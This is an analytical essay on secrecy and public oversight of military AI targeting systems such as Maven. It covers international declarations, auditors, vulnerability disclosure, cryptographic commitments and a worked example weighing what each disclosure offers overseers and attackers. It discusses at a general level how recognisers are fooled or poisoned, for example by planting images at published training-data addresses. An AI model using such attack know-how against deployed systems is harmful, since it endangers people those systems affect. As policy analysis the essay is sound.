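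The public relies on people with access to secrets, such as legislators, judges and the agencies' own lawyers, to check what the agencies do. Deeks argues that AI makes their jobs harder. A lawyer may be unable to find out what training data a contractor used, and so whether anyone obtained it illegally. Engineers also make decisions that lawyers and policymakers used to make when they choose what the software should prioritise. Secret technology caused legal errors before AI. The office that oversees American intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and misdescribed them to the court that supervises their use.

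Deeks's argument implies that a classified briefing isn't enough if nobody on the committee knows what to ask. Congress has had trouble understanding complicated secret technology even when it had access. Courts rarely hear such cases, and judges who do usually defer to the executive. A judge who demanded the reasons for a strike might also receive only a ranked list and a confidence score. Contractors are harder to scrutinize because the US freedom of information law doesn't apply to them. Deeks wants lawyers and military operators to work closely with the engineers who build and test the systems.

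Minab fits Deeks's argument only in part. An official could explain the old record, the disconnected tool and the ignored warnings without understanding a neural network. Ordinary secrecy was enough to keep that explanation from Congress. Deeks also expects AI to make leaks a weaker check on the executive, but officials leaked a great deal about this strike. Most of it concerned databases, staffing and commanders. They revealed much less about how Maven came to recommend the school, perhaps because few of them knew.

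### Commanders who can't tell when a system is failing

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, they complain that companies often keep their methods secret for fear of losing a commercial advantage, while the army needs to know what it can safely use the product for. They suggest that companies keep their AI systems closed to the market but let trusted government partners audit them.

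They also point out that explanations of an object detector often get worse when the data differs from what it was trained on. The detector itself is also likely to make more mistakes on such data. A commander who moves a detector trained on fields to the desert could therefore lose both accuracy and the means of noticing the loss. Good explanations can't replace testing the detector in the desert.

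An older automated weapon shows what can happen without that understanding. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically. Kane and Chaudhry recount that a Pentagon advisory panel found operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions stopped holding.

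The latest public test results for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. An analyst who knew only the overall figure would trust Maven too much in those conditions.

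These figures became public through a Bloomberg report, so they offer a small test of the worry that disclosing a system's weaknesses helps an enemy exploit them. An enemy could conclude that it should move its vehicles in bad weather, but armies have always done that to hide from human observers. A breakdown by type of net or decoy would be more dangerous. The figures are now two years old, and legislators can't tell from public information whether the version of Maven that helped select targets in Iran was any better.

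Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, even inside the programme, knows how many of its identifications in Iran were correct. They blame a lack of capacity more than secrecy. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Internal review can replace outside scrutiny only if it has enough staff.

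### What outside testers have found

The Pentagon has sometimes invited outsiders to attack its systems. More than 1,400 people registered for Hack the Pentagon, a 2016 trial on some of its public websites. Over 250 of them reported at least one flaw, and the Pentagon accepted 138 reports as valid and new. The trial cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, said that hiring a firm to do a similar review would have cost more than $1 million. But the hackers found ordinary flaws in websites that anybody could already visit, so the trial is weak evidence about the risk of opening a targeting system to strangers.

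The Pentagon's AI office later tried something similar with language models. In a pilot it reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, but the office gave no comparable figure for how many were serious. Most of the testers worked for the government, but they didn't work for the models' developers, and they could recognise a dangerous medical answer.

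DARPA has also shown that an agency can publish its testing methods while keeping its systems secret. Its GARD programme, on defending AI against deception, released software for testing models against attacks and more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. Anyone, including an enemy, can use these to test a defence, but they don't include the weights or sensors of a fielded weapon. DARPA's SABER programme is more relevant to battlefield AI because its testers attack drones and vehicles in realistic conditions. Legislators would learn a lot from how often these attacks succeed, though DARPA would have good reason to withhold the details of any that worked.

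### Do officials overvalue what they hide?

Outside testing is harder to arrange when officials think every detail is valuable. An undated Airforce Technology article on cyberwarfare argues that they usually overestimate the value of their secrets. Secret applications grow out of open research, so rivals can often develop them independently. Spies supply some of what rivals can't work out themselves, and enemies can study the traces a weapon leaves when it is used. The harms of secrecy are easier to overlook. For instance, Israel kept its network attack aircraft separate from the rest of its air force, although military officials thought connecting the aircraft to the wider network would make them more effective.

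The article offers historical examples but no measurements, which Léveillé (2019) tries to supply in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*. In a 2017 image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries scored above 95%, and in a contest to fool an image classifier, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%. He infers that a secret military laboratory is unlikely to do much better than the public, so an enemy would gain little from its algorithms. He proposes publishing algorithms and some datasets, letting outsiders stage mock attacks on them, and keeping their intended military uses secret.

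His figures suggest that a published algorithm wouldn't help a rival build a much better recogniser of its own, but they don't measure how much it would help the rival fool the American one. That depends on whether attacks developed against one model also work on another. Publishing real target images would also give the rival better material for building a surrogate model. He was writing in 2019, when the leading AI companies published much more of their work than they do now.

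The experiments on attacks suggest that officials could be both withholding and releasing the wrong details. Secrecy did almost nothing to protect RAND's image classifier, but hiding some of the features of a malicious-app detector stopped most of the poisoning attacks that would otherwise have worked. It would therefore be a mistake to guard the classifier's architecture while publishing the detector's feature list. Léveillé suggests using contests and hackathons to check when his theory holds before deciding what to release.

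## How governments decide what to tell and what to withhold

Governments have mostly decided what to disclose without the kind of experiment Léveillé recommends. Diplomats agree on texts in which states promise to share "appropriate" information. Each state's officials then decide what counts as appropriate, under secrecy rules that often predate the AI systems.

### Openness for insiders

The clearest example is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. By January 2025, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Marijan. These states agree that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Most of those items are high on the ladder of disclosure, but the audience is limited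 to defence personnel.

Everyone else gets a weaker promise, that endorsing states will "release appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the declaration. The text doesn't define "appropriate" or appoint anyone to check compliance, so a government could arguably keep this promise by publishing a page of general policy.

The declaration's sentence about defence personnel may require more of contractors than of governments. An army can't audit data sources that its supplier refuses to reveal, a problem that Deeks and the Dutch defence researchers describe. A government that took the declaration seriously would have to require access to those sources in its contracts.

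### "Premature" at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. One session in April 2015 dealt with transparency. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban on these weapons, published notes on who said what.

China, India, Belarus and Russia called the subject premature. India warned that talking only about transparency would legitimise the production of autonomous weapons. Russia said this was because "the subject is not fully defined", and it doubted that countries developing the technology would be open about it, given commercial interests and competitive advantage. Sweden wanted to develop the proposals for sharing information, and Germany thought the treaty could provide a framework for national policies as a first step.

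The objections recorded in these notes were about definitions, politics and commerce. None of the ten states that spoke is recorded as arguing that openness would help an enemy attack the weapons. But the campaign is an interested party and its notes are short summaries, so it may have left that argument out even if a delegate made it.

Russia has since disclosed some general policy. In March 2023 it gave the same talks a paper on how its armed forces would develop and use weapons with AI. *AI and International Security*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes the paper's list of risks, which includes "hacking and reprogramming by perpetrators". Russia described this as a danger of using such weapons and did not give it as a reason to withhold information about them.

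The General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in December 2024, adopting its first resolution on the subject. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout an AI system's life and requested a report from the secretary-general. The UN published member states' replies with that report. SIPRI notes that the Assembly later agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. This process gives states a reason to publish their views, but they can do so without naming any system they use.

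### What states promised in A Coruña

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, bring governments together with companies and researchers. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the final document at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, while about 60 had endorsed the texts of the two earlier summits. The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Ukraine and Pakistan but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

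A refusal to sign doesn't necessarily mean a state objected to sharing information. Waldersee (2026), who covered the summit for Reuters, reported that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, says it is unclear whether there will be another summit.

REAIM (2026) is the clearest case of named states citing security as a limit on disclosure. Its 45 endorsers invite governments to share their policies, oversight arrangements and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments "where consistent with national security". A similar phrase limits visits to military facilities. Joint seminars, tabletop exercises and arrangements for communicating in a crisis have no such limit, presumably because they needn't reveal much. The security exception also covers the structure of a country's oversight bodies, even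 though knowing it would be of little use to anyone trying to fool a recognition system.

A different part of the text calls on states to protect the integrity, availability and confidentiality of their data against "poisoning or other manipulation", including by terrorists. At the summit, an official from Spain's National Cryptologic Center also warned about poisoned datasets, according to Heise's *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither the document nor the official, as reported, connects poisoning to the sharing of policies. Protection against poisoning is a more specific reason for keeping training data confidential than the general reference to national security.

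REAIM also calls for audit trails, incident reporting and clear procedures for investigating an operation afterward, but doesn't say who may read the results. A government could follow all these recommendations and still leave outsiders knowing as little as they do about Minab.

### American secrecy rules

In March 2024 the United States called the UN talks on autonomous weapons a "uniquely valuable forum" for promoting transparency, Marijan reports. But the American military doesn't share its legal reviews of specific weapons, although it encourages other countries to conduct such reviews, according to Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS.

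American civilian agencies have to publish lists of the ways they use AI. The executive order that created these lists in December 2020 left out AI used in defence and national security systems, and White House guidance in 2024 excused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses. The 2024 exemption covered all of a department's software, whether or not listing it could help an enemy, so the Pentagon didn't have to list a targeting system or a chatbot that answers questions about pay.

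President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about weapons, or about the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems related to national security, only if they can describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information should stay unclassified.

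This is close to asking how much a disclosure would help an enemy. But the official who decides often works for the organisation that the disclosure would embarrass, and doesn't need to cite an experiment. Almost any table of a recogniser's errors would count as information about a vulnerability. The order doesn't help officials distinguish an error rate that an enemy could exploit from one that mostly matters to a court.

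The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly about speed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Publishing the 30-day target may help an enemy a little. A rival that knows the Pentagon's suppliers could guess which model will come next, buy access to the public version, and look for weaknesses before American soldiers have used it.

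### What confidence-building measures would reveal

Romansky (2025) writes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* that competition over AI has encouraged the perception that states must trade security against law and ethics. Confidence-building measures are an attempt to find information that states can share without giving up much security. The last column of this table is a judgment about how an enemy might use each disclosure.

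| Proposal | What a state would reveal | What it could offer an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange procedures for using autonomous weapons (SIPRI, 2015) | Who approves an attack and how much control a human has | Predictable behaviour to exploit |
| Describe how the military tests AI (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) | Test methods, but not technical capabilities | Ideas for testing its own systems |
| Agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) | How a ship or aircraft reacts if another approaches or fires | A way to approach safely or provoke a reaction |
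| Describe how lawyers review weapons (UNIDIR, 2024) | The steps and the departments involved | Almost nothing |
| Report each year to an international registry (CIGI, 2025) | Types of system, safety measures, incidents and near misses | Conditions in which systems fail, if the reports are detailed |

SIPRI's 2015 proposal covers procedures rather than designs. According to Stop Killer Robots, SIPRI's Ian Anthony also told the UN meeting that each country should appoint an office to collect information and that governments should meet more than once a year. These steps would pose almost no security risk.

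Horowitz and Scharre warn that if a country explains how to test AI well, its rivals may learn to build weapons that work better. They think the country could reduce this risk by sharing only high-level information about its procedures. They also point out that a rival's unreliable weapons could cause an accidental war. UNIDIR's report describes an extreme case, in which poisoned data contributes to an autonomous launch platform mistaking a rocket test for a nuclear attack. A state that poisoned such a system might be the first one it attacked.

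One advantage of rules for encounters at sea or in the air is that other countries can see whether a drone follows them without inspecting its code. Horowitz and Scharre discuss a rule under which an autonomous ship would fire back if attacked but wouldn't fire first. An enemy could exploit this by sailing close to the ship to film it or jam its sensors. But the rule would also reduce the chance that a misunderstanding would start a war, and a navy could confine it to peacetime.

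Another proposal is to mark vehicles to show how autonomous they are. This seems riskier if the marks stay on in wartime, since the enemy would see which vehicles have no human watching for tricks, such as a person approaching under a cardboard box.

UNIDIR's 2023 report mostly maps risks and ends with questions about which measures to adopt. Its follow-up, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2024), makes more concrete proposals. Puscas also asked delegates at a workshop to score possible measures for political acceptability, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored 3.7, and publishing good practice for testing AI scored 3.5. Paying to train other countries' legal reviewers scored 3.3, while publishing general information about legal reviews scored 3.0. Puscas suggests that states may be less inclined to share information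 about their own reviews. The results cover only the states that attended, and the workshop's rules prevented her from saying who said what.

The newest of these proposals is in *Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025), a CIGI policy brief published in December. It proposes a voluntary registry, perhaps run by the UN, to which states would report their military AI doctrines, types of system, safety measures, incidents and near misses. If an accident affected another country, the state responsible would notify that country through a secure channel.

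The incident reports would probably be the most useful part of the registry, and the most sensitive. Suppose a recogniser mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher at dusk, and an analyst stops the strike. Reporting the error and saying that analysts now make a second check would help other countries avoid the same accident, but adding the light level, the camera angle and the bus's shape would help an enemy trick the recogniser.

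Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to submit forms about their research, but Puscas writes that submissions have been scant and inconsistent. Some states lack staff, but a bigger problem is that others don't want to take part. A state may also submit wrong information because its agencies failed to coordinate, and other states could mistake the error for deception.

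Inspections would give stronger evidence. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto recommends drawing on a set of European measures whose 1990 version already included annual exchanges of military information and on-site inspections. For software, though, Coe and Vaynman describe the problem that an inspection thorough enough to serve as proof may also reveal too much.

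### Ways to tell some people more than others

A government can give different people different amounts of detail about a military AI system, depending on what they need and what an attacker could do with that information. Five methods of doing this look useful, though each leaves some problems unsolved.

A legislature or court appoints a few technical experts as auditors, and the government gives them security clearances. They read the test results, examine records of real operations and run their own tests on a copy of the model in a secure building. Then they write a secret report and a public summary, and the military checks the summary for secrets before its release.

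Few people are likely to have both the security clearance and the skill at attacking neural networks that an auditor would need. The armed force could also withhold files from auditors or edit their summary until it contains very little information. A law could partly solve this by letting auditors announce that they were refused access, without revealing what was in the files. Spies would also target the auditors, but five more people add little risk to a system with 100,000 users.

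**Sharing with allies.** Two allied governments first agree on how to protect the information and who else may see it, then exchange test results or give each other a copy of the model to attack. An ally can be a good tester because it has different vehicles, terrain and engineers, and didn't build the system. If its own troops will be fighting nearby, it may also need to know how the system fails.

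Marijan says it is unclear how open governments will be, even with allies. Each copy of a model given to an ally is another that spies could steal, and the ally's engineers will keep what they have learned from it even if relations get worse. Sharing test results would create less of this risk than sharing the model's weights.

Officials can delay a document's release until a certain date or event. Under the American order, they should choose the earliest date they can justify. If they can't identify one, the default is 10 years, which they can extend to 25. Periods this long may suit the design of a submarine, but they are long for a recogniser that engineers retrain every few months.

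Governments might do better to disclose a fault once engineers have repaired it. The engineers would retrain the model, repeat the old attack on the new version, and publish the result if the attack no longer worked. But they can test only the attacks they know about, and the new model may still be vulnerable to others. Delay also weakens accountability, because by the time the public learns about a mistake, the officials responsible may have left.

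In coordinated vulnerability reporting, someone who finds a flaw tells the owner privately. The owner confirms and repairs it, and the finder publishes the details after the repair or an agreed deadline. Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days for a repair. The Pentagon has accepted reports about its public websites since 2016.

The main obstacle to using this method for a military model is that honest outsiders don't have the access they need to test it. Repairs may also take longer than 90 days, and a partial repair could leave the published attack working. The method is more practical for libraries and commercial models that both armies and civilians use, where a warning helps many defenders at once, as in Swire's information sharing. But a government that finds a flaw in a widely used model may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to attack others. The United States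 has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose or withhold such flaws in ordinary software.

**Cryptographic commitments.** An army could publish a hash of its model, as it could for a dataset, and prove later which model it used without publishing the model now. Let *w* be the file of weights, *r* a long random number and *H* the hash function. The army joins *r* and *w* together, calculates

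*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *w*)

and publishes *c* before it deploys the model. In practice, nobody can recover the weights from *c*, and the army can't later find a different model that gives the same *c*. The random number prevents an enemy from testing guesses. Without it, an enemy who suspected that the army was using an unmodified public model could hash that model and compare the results.

The drone records each picture, the model's output and the model version. Every day, the army publishes a hash of these records, again computed with a random number. If a strike goes wrong, the army gives a security-cleared auditor the weights, the random numbers and the records. The auditor checks that the weights and records match the published hashes, then runs the model on the picture to see whether it gives the recorded output.

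A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to show the auditor the weights. This is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the army would prove that it knows some *r* and *w* for which

*H*(*r* ‖ *w*) = *c* and *f*_w(*x*) = *y*

where *f*_w is the model with those weights. Kroll and colleagues suggested using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to hold governments to their own decision rules in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The proofs used to be far too slow for large models, but Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A drone's recogniser is usually much smaller, and the army could produce the proof after the flight.

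But the proof shows only that the committed model gives output *y* for picture *x*, not that the drone was running that model or that the picture came from its camera. Tamper-resistant hardware could sign each picture and record the model's version, but a rival state would have to trust hardware that the army controls. An army could also commit to ten models and later reveal whichever one made it look best. To prevent this, the army could publish a numbered commitment for each version, with the dates the fleet used it. Small differences in how computers round numbers could also make an honest rerun give a slightly different score.

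Commitments would also work for an army that picks each drone's model at random and publishes the odds but hides the choice. It could commit to each choice in advance and reveal it after retiring the models, so that auditors could check whether the army had followed the published odds.

### A worked example

A hypothetical army has 300 drones, each with a colour camera, a thermal camera and a recogniser that labels vehicles as tanks, lorries or buses. Engineers started with a public model and trained it further on 20,000 pictures, some from websites. They need three months to retrain the model, test it and install it on every drone. Replacing the cameras would take two years.

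In the table below, E marks entries based on experiments and J marks entries based on judgment. The recovery times are all marked J because they follow from the invented figures.

| What the army publishes | What an overseer gains | What an attacker gains | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the recogniser exists | A system to ask about (J) | A reason to look for weaknesses (J) | None needed (J) |
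| Its purpose, and the rule that an analyst must confirm each target | A standard for judging a strike (J) | The knowledge that a decoy must also fool a person (J) | Weeks, to change the rule and train analysts (J) |
| Its overall error rate | Some idea of whether it is good enough to use (J) | Very little (J) | None needed (J) |
| Error rates by terrain, light and camouflage | The conditions in which the army shouldn't rely on it (J) | The conditions in which to hide (J) | Three months, if suitable pictures exist (J) |
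| The types of camera | Whether it can work at night (J) | The signals that a decoy must imitate (J) | Two years (J) |
| The web addresses of training pictures, before the engineers download them | A way to check where the data comes from (J) | A place to plant poisoned pictures (E) | Three months after someone notices (J) |
| The architecture | Whether the design suits the task (J) | A slightly better surrogate (E) | Three months or more (J) |
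| That it has a defence against altered pictures | Whether the army took precautions (J) | Up to about one percentage point more errors (E) | Three months (J) |
| The weights | The chance to test the model independently (J) | Stronger attacks, at least on digital pictures (E) | Three months, or longer if the next version shares its weaknesses (J) |

The attacks in the E entries used civilian data, and most were digital. RAND's printed patterns failed at height even though they were designed with full knowledge of the detectors, so the value of the weights to an enemy on the ground is much less certain than the E suggests.

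None of the entries for overseers is based on an experiment. Researchers have measured how much attackers gain from information about a system, but they have hardly tested whether it helps legislators or auditors find mistakes. The army could test this by planting ten faults in copies of the recogniser, then giving one team of auditors only the test results and another team the weights as well. If the team with the weights found nine faults and the other team found eight, there would be little reason to give auditors the weights.

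The types of camera take longer to change than anything else in the table, which is another reason to guard them more carefully than the architecture. But if an enemy has already recovered the cameras from a wreck, publishing their names adds very little risk.

Suppose legislators ask how often the recogniser mistakes a bus for a military vehicle. The army tests it on 1,000 pictures of buses, 800 taken in daytime and 200 at dusk. It makes 6 mistakes in the daytime pictures (0.75%) and 24 in the dusk pictures (12%). The overall rate is 3%, and the army could publish that figure without revealing the problem at dusk.

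But if half of the drones' missions take place at dusk, 3% is misleading. The rate that matters is the average for real missions:

0.5 × 0.75% + 0.5 × 12% ≈ 6.4%

The army could publish the 6.4% error rate and explain that it had weighted the results to match its missions. Legislators would learn how serious the problem is, and the enemy wouldn't learn which conditions cause most of the mistakes. A cleared auditor would need the full breakdown to check the calculation, and the analysts who confirm targets at dusk would need the breakdown too.
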